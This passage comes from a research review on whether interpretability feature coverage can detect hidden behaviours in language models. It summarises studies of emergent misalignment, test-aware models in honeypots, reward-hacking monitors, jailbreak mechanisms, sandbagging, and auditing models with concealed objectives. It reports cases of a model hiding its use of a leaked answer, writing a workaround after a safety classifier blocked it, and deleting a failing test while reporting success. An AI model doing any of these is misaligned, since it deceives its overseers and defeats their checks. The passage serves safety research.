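That range includes small effects, and the researchers classified each feature by the strongest result from several ways of inserting words. In the 14 combinations that the main text reports in full, inserting a few words still had a large effect (a rise of at least 0.8 standard deviations) on 23% to 66% of features, with an average of 44%.

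For 248 of the features that passed this test, the researchers had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, write counterexamples. Some contained no reasoning but activated the feature to more than half its previous maximum. Others paraphrased real reasoning but left the feature below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 features met the researchers' definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

The standard is strict because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples for each feature. A feature that fails might still fire correctly on most ordinary text. Ma and colleagues also note that a model may spread its reasoning over many features, so that no single feature tracks it.

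The researchers suggest a reason why dictionaries might learn the vocabulary instead of the reasoning. Suppose a hidden state contains a cue, such as the word "wait", with a strength of 1 along a single direction. The reasoning has the same total strength but is spread over 100 directions, at about 0.1 each. The penalty that keeps most features inactive shrinks every entry by a fixed amount, say 0.3, and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue keeps a strength of 0.7, but nearly all the reasoning disappears. By the researchers' formula, less than 0.3% of its squared strength remains, even if the dictionary has a perfect direction for every part of it.

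Lies differ in subject, wording and method, but stories about lying share words such as "lied" and "betrayed". If someone chooses a feature because it is more active on deceptive text, it could turn out to respond to those words rather than to lying.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

The best positive evidence comes from features that nobody had labelled as deception. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance. These models often start to behave maliciously on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, when OpenAI's GPT-4o was trained on bad car advice and then asked for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

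The researchers used a dictionary of 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after such training. They looked for the features whose average activation on 44 test questions had risen most, and checked which of these could change the model's behaviour. They called the strongest one "toxic persona". It is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. The change in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

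The feature's activation also rose before the main behavioural test detected misalignment. It rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the models still scored 0% for misalignment on the test. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature also became more active in a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking. That model scored 0% on the main test too, but further tests found it more likely to disable oversight and to answer confidently when the answer required tools it didn't have.

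This impressive result is hard to apply to test coverage. The comparison distinguishes between whole models by averaging over many answers, and it relies on having an earlier version known to be better behaved. The original GPT-4o could presumably activate the feature too, for instance on a role-playing jailbreak, so a tester might mark it as covered both before and after the bad training. The useful signal was how strongly the feature was active on ordinary questions, which a yes-or-no count doesn't record.

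The labels would not have helped a tester find it either, because none of the ten features with the most influence on misalignment has a label about deception or sabotage. Most concern sarcasm, fiction or negative reviews. The toxic persona feature was not very active in some models trained on human-written answers, even though they gave a mixture of incoherent and misaligned responses. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect.

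A smaller experiment, which compared the reward-hacking model with the original, did find a "deception" feature. This feature is highly active on conversations in which one character lies to another, and turning it up made GPT-4o more deceptive. It may therefore be involved both when the model reads about lies and when it tells them.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. Training on bad examples strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the origins of the features that influenced behaviour, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. If models' misaligned personas come from fiction, we would expect fiction to activate the same features.

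### Features for suspecting a test

Developers have also started to look at features when they evaluate new models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, compares an early version from partway through training with the final one. Some of the comparison used honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. In one, the model can delete incriminating files during a maintenance window when nobody is logging its actions.

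The "fake or suspicious content" feature showed the largest increase in activation on the honeypots. Features for fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety also activated more strongly on one or more of the misalignment tests. Activations on ordinary documents hardly changed. For the honeypots, Anthropic recorded features only while the model read the prompt, so the model's own remarks about being tested can't have caused the increase.

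The final model said it suspected a test in over 80% of 100 honeypots, and it misbehaved in none of them. Suppressing some of the directions linked to this suspicion raised misbehaviour to as much as 8–9%. But across 1,000 responses from the earlier version, the four features were only slightly better than chance at distinguishing individual aligned responses from misaligned ones when the model hadn't mentioned a test.

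Features for suspecting a test cause an unusual problem for coverage, because a test that activates them is less informative. Suppose a suite has 1,000 opportunities to cheat, and these features are active in 900 of them. Only the other 100 provide much evidence of what the model does when it expects no one to check. An ordinary coverage figure would rise when the suspicion features activate, and would give the suite full credit for all 1,000 opportunities. A tester could count only the opportunities where the suspicion features are inactive, but "fake or suspicious content" is also active on false statements and fabricated terms, so this rule would exclude good tests of fraud detection.

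The comparison found no growth in features for deception or secrecy. Anthropic finds this mildly reassuring but says the experiments are far from conclusive. That caution seems right, since the labelled deception features mostly stayed inactive during the lies in *The Secret Agenda*.

### Features during real cover-ups

By April 2026, Anthropic was using features to search training transcripts of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. An automated pipeline generated pairs of contrasting texts and used them to find features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and awareness of being evaluated. It then flagged transcripts in which a feature's highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set.

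This cut-off would flag about 1% of ordinary transcripts for any single feature, and about 18% across 20 independent features. Claude therefore sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and Anthropic discarded the groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. People then reviewed the most worrying ones. The need to discard some groups suggests that text about deception activates these features often enough to make false alarms a problem.

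Some of the remaining cases are convincing. In one session from an early version, the user had told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. The model then wrote a search that was accidentally too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying feature was active while it wrote the search, but features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active when the answer appeared. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active while the model submitted the leaked number and widened its confidence interval to look "tight but not implausibly tight".

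The contrast between the accident and the cover-up suggests that these features track more than the subject of the task. But the model was reasoning openly about how not to look suspicious, so the features could have been responding to what it wrote. In another case, a safety classifier blocked a dangerous setting and the model wrote a workaround. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, even though its text mentioned neither. Anthropic concludes only that the features tracked the model getting around a check. A tool that puts internal activity into words described the model as viewing the workaround as legitimate.

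In a third case, the model had instructions to make failing tests pass without modifying any test files. It deleted a test file that its own fix had broken, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. On about 10% of the tokens, the same tool described thoughts about how a grader would judge the work, but the researchers found no feature for awareness of a grader. They suspect the dictionary was too small to have learned one. The tool can invent details, so its descriptions aren't conclusive evidence that the model had those thoughts.

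These are selected cases, so they don't show how often a model covers up its actions while the features stay silent.

### A monitor for reward hacking

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, measured the accuracy of a monitor for reward hacking. They trained two versions of each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both versions, and a simple classifier to predict from the autoencoders' features which version had produced each token. The monitor averages the classifier's output over the tokens of an answer and over several layers, and flags the answer if the average is at least 0.5.

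The researchers compared its decisions with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers. They also tested it on versions trained on mixtures, with between 5% and 90% reward-hacking examples, which the monitor had never seen. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged answers that really are hacks) with recall (the share of hacks that the monitor flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

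| Share of reward-hacking examples in training | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

A perfect score in the first row means the monitor matched GPT-4o's label on every answer, presumably because neither flagged any hacks. The other scores don't reveal the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. An F1 of 0.76 could mean the monitor caught every hack but 39% of its alarms were false, or that it had no false alarms but missed 39% of the hacks. A monitor may also score well without distinguishing hacks from other answers. If 80% of a model's answers are hacks, a monitor that flags every answer has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89.

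The classifier may partly detect the style that comes with the training data, because its labels recorded which version of the model was writing, not whether a particular answer was a hack. It also combines many features, so it doesn't identify a single "reward hacking" feature for a tester to cover.

When the models reasoned before answering, the signal in Llama was strongest early on and then faded, while in Qwen it grew towards the end. A tester who records features only at the start of an answer could therefore miss the signal in Qwen.

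*IR³* (2026) looks for reward hacking in the reward instead. It reconstructs the reward function that a model seems to be optimising and trains a sparse autoencoder on that function's internal activity. Each score then breaks down into one contribution per feature, equal to the feature's activation times a fixed weight. If a feature for a confident tone added more to the score than a feature for correct arithmetic, a tester would know to investigate the tone feature. Unlike a label, the weight directly measures a feature's effect on the score, but someone still has to decide whether the feature represents real quality or a trick.

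### Features compared with linear probes

A tester who has labelled examples of a behaviour can look for it without a dictionary of features by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, directly on the model's hidden states. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared such probes with classifiers that use a small selection of features, usually 16 or 128.

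They used 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each dataset, they chose the method that scored best on validation data and measured its accuracy on new examples. They did this once with only ordinary methods and once with feature-based methods added. With plenty of balanced data, a feature-based classifier scored best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding feature-based methods slightly lowered average performance on the new examples. Adding them brought no overall gain when examples were scarce or unbalanced, and feature-based classifiers did no better than ordinary ones when some labels were wrong.

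On eight datasets where the test data differed from the training data, including translations into other languages, feature-based classifiers often did worse than ordinary probes, although a feature for a concept should still fire when the concept appears in a new form. So if a tester already has examples of special-casing, a plain probe is probably the better detector. Wilhelm and colleagues' monitor should also be compared with a plain probe, because their main experiments don't show whether the dictionary contributed anything.

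Probes also have weaknesses. The classifier that flagged "How to make a bread" as harmful was a probe that had learned the wording of its training prompts. Anthropic built a probe for test awareness by contrasting prompts that mention a test with prompts that don't, and found it noisy and only weakly correlated with the tool that describes a model's internal activity in words.

The results of Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a tester shouldn't treat a feature as a reliable detector just because its label names the right concept. A dictionary may still be useful for suggesting new tests, even if its features do worse than probes on known concepts.

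### Telling stories, temptations and lies apart

A tester could use the party game to find out which of these a feature tracks. This would take three sets of 100 runs. In the first, the model summarises a game in which someone else lied. In the other two, the model plays the Fascist leader, and the tester separates the runs in which it admits this from those in which it lies. The role stays the same across these two sets so that a feature that responds to the words "you are the Fascist leader" isn't mistaken for one that detects lying. The table shows invented results for three features, all labelled "deception".

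| Feature | Active when summarising another player's lie | Active when tempted but truthful | Active when lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 4% | 5% |
| Q | 12% | 90% | 91% |
| R | 6% | 5% | 85% |

P tracks text about deception, Q tracks the temptation to lie, and only R tracks the model's own lies. The 100 summaries would still cover all three, since even R is active in six of them. The suite would therefore have full coverage of "deception", although the model never had a reason to lie in any of the summaries.

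Recording features only while the model writes its answer wouldn't fix this, because the answer might be a summary or a story. Leaving out the summaries wouldn't fix it either, because R is active by mistake in five of the 100 truthful runs, so those runs alone cover all three features. The tester would have to compare how often each feature is active in the different sets, which would require some examples of real lies.

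## Does an active feature show that a mechanism was used?

Feature R in the invented party-game results is active mainly when the model lies, but it may not help to produce the lie. Other features might determine the answer while R only responds to them. To find out whether an answer depended on a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the answer changes, or estimate the effect of doing so.

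### Ablation, steering and attribution

Ablation removes a feature's contribution. If a feature has activation z and direction v, the researcher subtracts z × v from the hidden state and runs the rest of the model. If the answer changes, it depended on the feature. Steering instead adds a multiple of v to see whether the feature can push the model towards some behaviour, even on prompts where the feature is normally inactive.

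Ablating every feature in a dictionary of two million would take two million runs per prompt. Attribution estimates all these effects at once. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, use this formula at each token of a prompt:

attribution = −(g · v) × ((h − h̄) · v)

Here h is the hidden state and h̄ is its average over many prompts. The gradient g is the slope of the loss with respect to h. The loss is low when the model gives the answer a high probability. Suppose the hidden state is 4 units above average along v, and each unit lowers the loss by 0.05. The attribution is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, so removing the feature should multiply the answer's probability by about e^−0.2, or 0.82. Even a feature 40 units above average has an attribution of zero if the loss doesn't depend on it.

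Strongly active features often have only a weak influence on what a model writes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which have a recognisable effect on the text it writes. Few features had both high input and high output scores. Discarding those with low output scores made steering two to three times more effective. A tester who chooses "cheating" features by reading the passages that activate them will therefore tend to pick input features, which may have little effect on whether the model cheats.

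### When either of two features is enough

Suppose a coding assistant hard-codes an answer if it detects either an expected output in the prompt (feature A) or the name of a test file (feature B). Its tendency to hard-code is min(1, a + b), where a and b are the activations of A and B.

| Feature A | Feature B | Tendency to hard-code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

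When both features are active, ablating only one changes nothing, so a researcher who ablates them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Attribution also misses the effect, because the formula is flat where the sum is 2, so both slopes are zero. Steering would reveal the effect, because turning on A when both are inactive raises the tendency from 0 to 1. Ablating both together would also work, but a prompt with 50 active features has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples to try.

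*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls this arrangement an OR gate and shows that the kind of intervention most researchers use can't fully recover one. That intervention does recover AND gates, where removing either feature stops the behaviour.

In real models, a feature may also have been in use even if removing it makes little difference, because other parts of the model can compensate. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work on this "Hydra effect".

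The result of an ablation can also depend on what replaces the feature's value. A researcher can set it to zero or to its average, or resample it by copying the value from another prompt. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zeroing and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. Testers who report a coverage figure based on ablation would need to state which method they used.

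### A coverage rule from aircraft software

Developers of safety-critical aircraft software already use modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a criterion that NASA developed. It requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4".

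| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Across tests 1 and 2, every condition and the decision take both values, true and false. But all three conditions change together, so these two tests don't show which one changed the decision. The decision also changes within each pair of tests that differ in only one condition: tests 2 and 3 (the first condition), tests 3 and 4 (the second), and tests 1 and 4 (the third).

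This rule handles the OR gate in the coding assistant because it requires one test with only A active, one with only B active and one with neither active. A suite in which A and B are always active together would not satisfy the rule.

Sun and colleagues adapted the rule to neural networks as sign-sign coverage, which counts pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. A pair is covered if the suite contains two inputs between which both neurons change sign and no other neuron in the earlier layer does. Full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage, but the reverse isn't true.

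The rule keeps the other neurons' signs fixed but not their values, so it can credit the wrong neuron. This happens in the paper's example, where a second-layer neuron computes 2 × n₁ − 7 × n₂ + n₃ from the first layer's outputs.

| Input | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | Next neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Second | 0 | 2 | 0 | −14 |

Before the ReLU function, n₁ falls from 0.4 to −1, and it is the only one of the three to change sign (zero counts as positive). The next neuron also changes sign, so its pair with n₁ is covered. But if n₁ alone had changed, the next neuron would have fallen only to 0 and kept its sign, so the change of sign comes entirely from n₂.

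Sign-sign coverage also requires computation that grows quadratically, and Ren and colleagues left it out of their experiments. With 10,000 tests, there are about 50 million pairs to compare, and two layers of 4,096 neurons have about 17 million neuron pairs. Sun and colleagues got similar results on small digit classifiers by counting only the ten largest weights into each neuron, which would reduce the 17 million neuron pairs to about 41,000.

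A harder problem for language models is finding two prompts that differ in the sign of only one neuron. If each of 4,096 neurons had an independent 1% chance of differing, the chance that exactly one did would be about 1 in 18 quadrillion. Sun and colleagues made suitable images by slightly adjusting existing ones, but words can't be adjusted slightly. Changing a feature inside the model is much easier, although it may produce a hidden state that no real prompt would.

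### Counting cause-and-effect links

Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *CC*, proposed causality-aware coverage, which counts cause-and-effect links between neurons in adjacent layers. The network's wiring gives the full set of links, E. The tester then uses activations on the test suite to work out which links a statistical test can detect, Ê:

causality-aware coverage = |E ∩ Ê| / |E|

Ren and colleagues describe how the tester checks a link from neuron x to neuron y. Other neurons that feed y may vary along with x, so the tester first reduces each one's output in proportion to its covariance with x. For two such neurons with covariances of 3 and 1, the tester reduces the first by three quarters and the second by one quarter. The tester then recalculates y and checks whether it still depends on x.

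Ji and colleagues report that this criterion outperformed earlier ones, including on backdoor inputs, which contain a planted trigger. It comes closer to measuring use than an activation threshold does, but a link between adjacent layers may still have no effect on the answer, because later layers can cancel it or fail to use it. The criterion also scores the suite as a whole, so it doesn't show which test used the link.

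Relevance-based criteria instead start from the network's answer. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the answer's score among the neurons of the last layer, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons of the layer before, and so on back to the input. *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces one such criterion, which counts paths of neurons through the network. Ren and colleagues left this criterion out of their transformer study because they consider relevance propagation impractical in many testing situations and limited to models that classify rather than generate text. The second reason now seems weaker, since Dupre la Tour and Mossing cite recent work that uses relevance propagation to improve attribution in language models.

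### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended attribution from single features to chains of them. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, whose features stand in for the neurons of the feed-forward steps. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph that links the input tokens to active features, those features to later ones, and those to the answer. Each link's strength is the first feature's activation times a weight.

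A feature's influence on the answer is the sum of the strengths of all the paths from that feature to the answer. A path's strength is the product of the strengths of its links, after their signs are ignored and the links into each node are scaled to add up to one. If H supplies half of F's input, and F supplies 80% of the input to the answer, that path adds 0.4 to H's influence. This score predicted the effect of ablating a feature significantly better than the size of its activation did. That result is direct evidence that coverage based on activation is the wrong measure for a tester who wants to know whether the model used a feature.

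The graphs explain only part of a model's behaviour. When the features replaced the neurons of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts that were easy for the model. On any single prompt, researchers can add the missing parts back as "error nodes", which have no interpretation. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the answer came from the input tokens through features, and the rest started at error nodes. Simplifying a graph to a readable size typically loses about another 20% of the explanation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

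Some of the gaps in the graphs could hide a rival behaviour. The graphs treat attention as fixed, so they show that information moved from one token to another but not why. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that it copied the letter of the right option but omits how it identified that option. A graph might also omit the decision to look up an expected answer in a test file. Error nodes are another gap. When the model refused a scrambled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

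The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can affect behaviour. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are suppressed when it recognises a name, and it can make up an answer if they are suppressed by mistake. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that features for a helpful assistant became less active after training on bad advice, and that experiments linked these features causally to aligned behaviour. So a model may misbehave partly because a feature is suppressed, and a count of active features would not show this.

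### Attribution for misaligned answers

Dupre la Tour and Mossing used attribution to look for the causes of misaligned answers. They took a model trained on inaccurate health information and collected 35 pairs of answers, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer to the same prompt. They then ranked features by the difference in attribution between the two answers.

Gradient-based attribution can distinguish between different answers to the same prompt, which coverage of the prompt can't. The hidden states on the prompt are the same whichever answer follows, so the coverage count is the same too. The attribution differs because the gradient depends on which answer the researcher is trying to explain.

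The researchers checked the top 100 features by steering with each one and grading new answers. More of these features could increase or reduce misalignment than in a second set of 100, whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. A second experiment, with 148 pairs of answers, found the same pattern in a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same feature ranked first in both experiments. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%. Like the "toxic persona" feature, it would have been hard to find by its label, because it is most active on heated political argument.

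These figures measure how much one feature can change a model's behaviour. The study does not report how much of the original behaviour that feature explains. The method also requires existing examples of the bad behaviour.

### Reading a feature's effect from its weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, interpret features without using examples. They multiply a feature's direction by the matrix that turns hidden states into next-token scores to find which tokens the feature promotes. One feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". By their criteria, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma models promote a coherent group of tokens. This figure doesn't measure how much of the models' behaviour those features account for. Many of the other features may have effects that a list of tokens wouldn't show, such as changing which positions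 the next layer's attention heads attend to.

To test the method, they paired features that passed with features that didn't, matched for strength and active at the same position. They ablated each feature and measured the change in the score of the token that the passing feature promotes most. Ablating the passing feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for passing features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the matched features. The matched features might have affected other tokens, but the experiment shows that two equally active features can differ greatly in their effect on a particular output.

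Weights show what effects a feature can have, but not whether it had them on a given test. A tester could use the weights to choose which features to cover, then use ablation or attribution to check whether the features had those effects on each test.

### One behaviour, several mechanisms

A model can reach the same answer by more than one route. When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, one route goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the Texas features with California ones, which made the model answer "Sacramento". But the graph also contains a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. A suite of such questions might exercise only the shortcut, and a tester could not tell this from the correct answers.

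Jailbreaks may also work through several mechanisms. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods, and trained probes to predict from a model's hidden states which would succeed. The probes were at least 70% accurate for all five models, and over 80% accurate for three, on the kinds of attack used in their training. Average accuracy on other kinds was typically below 70%, and often no better than guessing, except for Mistral, which had no safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different mechanisms.

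The probes may instead have learned the wording of particular attacks, as the probe that flagged the bread recipe did. They could then fail on new attacks even if the mechanism were the same. But there is some independent evidence that the mechanisms differ. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) explains each jailbreak separately. Changing an average of six features was enough to make a model refuse again, whereas methods based on a general explanation often failed after 20 changes.

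If a rival behaviour can occur by several routes, a test of one route can miss the others. Suppose a cheating assistant is equally likely to use any of three routes, and a suite can expose only the first. The suite then has a one in three chance of exposing the cheating. By the earlier formula, a clean result lowers the probability of cheating only from 10% to 6.9%.

### What would it take to count circuits?

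A tester could count whole mechanisms instead of single features. Researchers use the word "circuit" for a small set of connected components that is causally responsible for a behaviour. A natural definition of coverage would be

circuit coverage = |{circuits that affect the answer on at least one test}| / |all circuits on the list|

The tester would need a list of circuits, a way to recognise the same circuit on different prompts, and an intervention to show that the circuit affected the answer. Making the list is the main obstacle, because researchers normally find a circuit by starting from examples of a known behaviour. They also tend to look for the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour. According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, such a circuit needs only one input to each OR gate, so the list would omit the alternative routes.

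A list could also count one mechanism several times. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, varying the inputs produced circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that this can happen whenever two sets of connections with little overlap make almost the same contribution to the answer.

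The choice of component also matters. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models. Circuits made of attention heads and feed-forward layers were consistent within a task, but ablating one task's circuit lowered accuracy on another task about as much as ablating that other task's own circuit. If coverage is measured with these components, testing one task might cover the circuits for all six. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to a task but much less consistent within it, so two test suites for the same task could appear to cover different mechanisms.

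Nobody appears to have published a coverage criterion over circuits for language models, though some of the tools for building one exist. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that draws attribution graphs for open models, and *CircuitKIT* (2026) combines tools for finding, evaluating and altering circuits. A simpler first step would be to keep features as the units but count a feature as covered only if its influence on an answer passes a threshold.

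Tracing a rival behaviour to its causes would be difficult if it never appeared during testing. If the assistant never cheats, for example, there is no cheating answer to analyse. A tester could write one and calculate which features would make it more likely, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing suggest that attribution works best on answers the model itself produced.

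## How could feature coverage be checked on models with known hidden behaviours?

Software testers judge a coverage criterion by planting faults in a program and seeing whether test suites with higher coverage catch more of them. Researchers could judge feature coverage the same way, by planting rival behaviours in models.

### Planted faults and the size of a test suite

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tried this on five large Java programs. They used a mutation testing tool to produce about 9,600 to 50,000 faulty versions of each program. They drew 31,000 suites at random from the programs' own tests, in fixed sizes of 3, 10, 30, 100 and so on. For each suite, they measured coverage and the share of faulty versions it detected.

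When the researchers ignored suite size, coverage correlated strongly with fault detection, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.95. But larger suites tend to have higher coverage and detect more faults, so size alone could explain much of this. When the researchers compared only suites of the same size, the correlation always fell. It fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero for Joda Time, a library for handling dates, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful, for Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents. Stricter criteria, such as branch coverage, gave almost the same results as statement coverage.

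Inozemtseva and Holmes also calculated the share of faults each suite detected among those in the code it ran. For HSQLDB, a database program, this share tended to fall as coverage rose, because the high-coverage suites ran a lot of code without catching many of the faults in it. The same could happen with feature coverage if a suite activates features related to cheating by mentioning it, without putting the model in a situation where it might cheat.

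In a study published the same year, other researchers compared 250 Java projects and reached a different conclusion. They found that statement coverage correlated strongly with the detection of planted faults, and that adding suite size did not improve the prediction. Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) tried to resolve the conflict in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*.

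Chen and colleagues argue that comparing only test suites of the same size can mislead. In their clearest example, 23 of 6,068 available tests detect a fault, so a random tenth of the tests detects it 91% of the time. Since nearly every suite succeeds, there is little variation to predict, and even a perfect criterion would have a correlation of only about 0.56 with fault detection. This objection applies less directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who scored each suite on thousands of faults instead of one. But Chen and colleagues also point out that developers don't write tests by drawing a fixed number at random.

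They instead built suites by adding tests that raised coverage, and compared each with a random suite of the same size. On 231 real faults, the coverage-guided suites did better on average. So coverage can be a useful guide for choosing tests even if it is a poor way to grade randomly drawn suites. This comparison is more relevant to feature coverage, because the most promising use of feature coverage is to suggest new tests.

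### Planted faults in neural networks

*DeepMutation* (2018) applied the method to neural networks, planting faults in the training data, the training program or the trained network. A later tool, DeepCrime, imitates real mistakes with 24 kinds of change, which alter such things as the training data, the loss function or the initial weights. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), these were drawn from 793 real faults, but DeepCrime makes only one change at a time, whereas real faults can combine several. *DeepMetis* (2021), which generates tests to catch more of the planted faults, explains that DeepCrime averages a test suite's score over the kinds of change, which keeps one easily caught kind with many variants from dominating the result.

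These are accidental mistakes, and many of them would make a network worse at its task, whereas a rival behaviour leaves the score unchanged. The nearest equivalent in language models is a model organism, which is deliberately trained to misbehave. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that such a model must reliably show the behaviour in the situations meant to trigger it and stay about as capable as the original. A less capable model might fail a test through incompetence, and a coverage study would wrongly count this as detecting the planted behaviour.

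### Teams looking for a concealed objective

In a 2025 exercise, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models favour (a reward model scores answers during training), and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that inspecting active features helped teams identify the objective.

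This is encouraging evidence that features can give investigators useful clues. But sparse autoencoders were only one of several techniques in the exercise, so the result doesn't show how much the features contributed. Four teams and one model are also too few to estimate a success rate.

A later exercise concerned sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The investigators did not use sparse autoencoders because training one for each model would have taken too long. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that the researchers still disagree about whether features would have helped. One feature they examined corresponded only weakly to the amount of sandbagging.

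### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or hard-coding test cases for impossible problems. They made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

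The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the model and use one additional tool. At the end it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any of them is right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 tool configurations. The table shows some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
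| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the agent has begun, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools looks inside the model. They work much better when another model writes a varied set of prompts for them. Without those prompts, they scored about 35%, no better than ordinary chat. Variety in the tests therefore seems to matter a great deal, and a useful coverage measure would have to improve on the variety that testers can get more easily without it.

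The sparse autoencoder gave little benefit overall, though it helped in some cases. One was a model sceptical of regulating AI, which showed this only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with features. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But two of the prompt-generating tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

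In the model that hard-codes test cases, features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The clue was relevant, but the agents still asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A list of silent features might be similarly hard to turn into good tests.

Sheshadri and colleagues used features as clues, not as a measure of coverage. The tool showed the agent the most active features on 50 general prompts, but they didn't measure how many features the agent's own questions activated, or whether runs that activated more features were more successful.

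### Changing what the model believes about its grader

Suppose one model does what its users want, while another does whatever it predicts its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) will reward. Ordinary tests can't distinguish the two models when the grader rewards what users want, however high the feature coverage.

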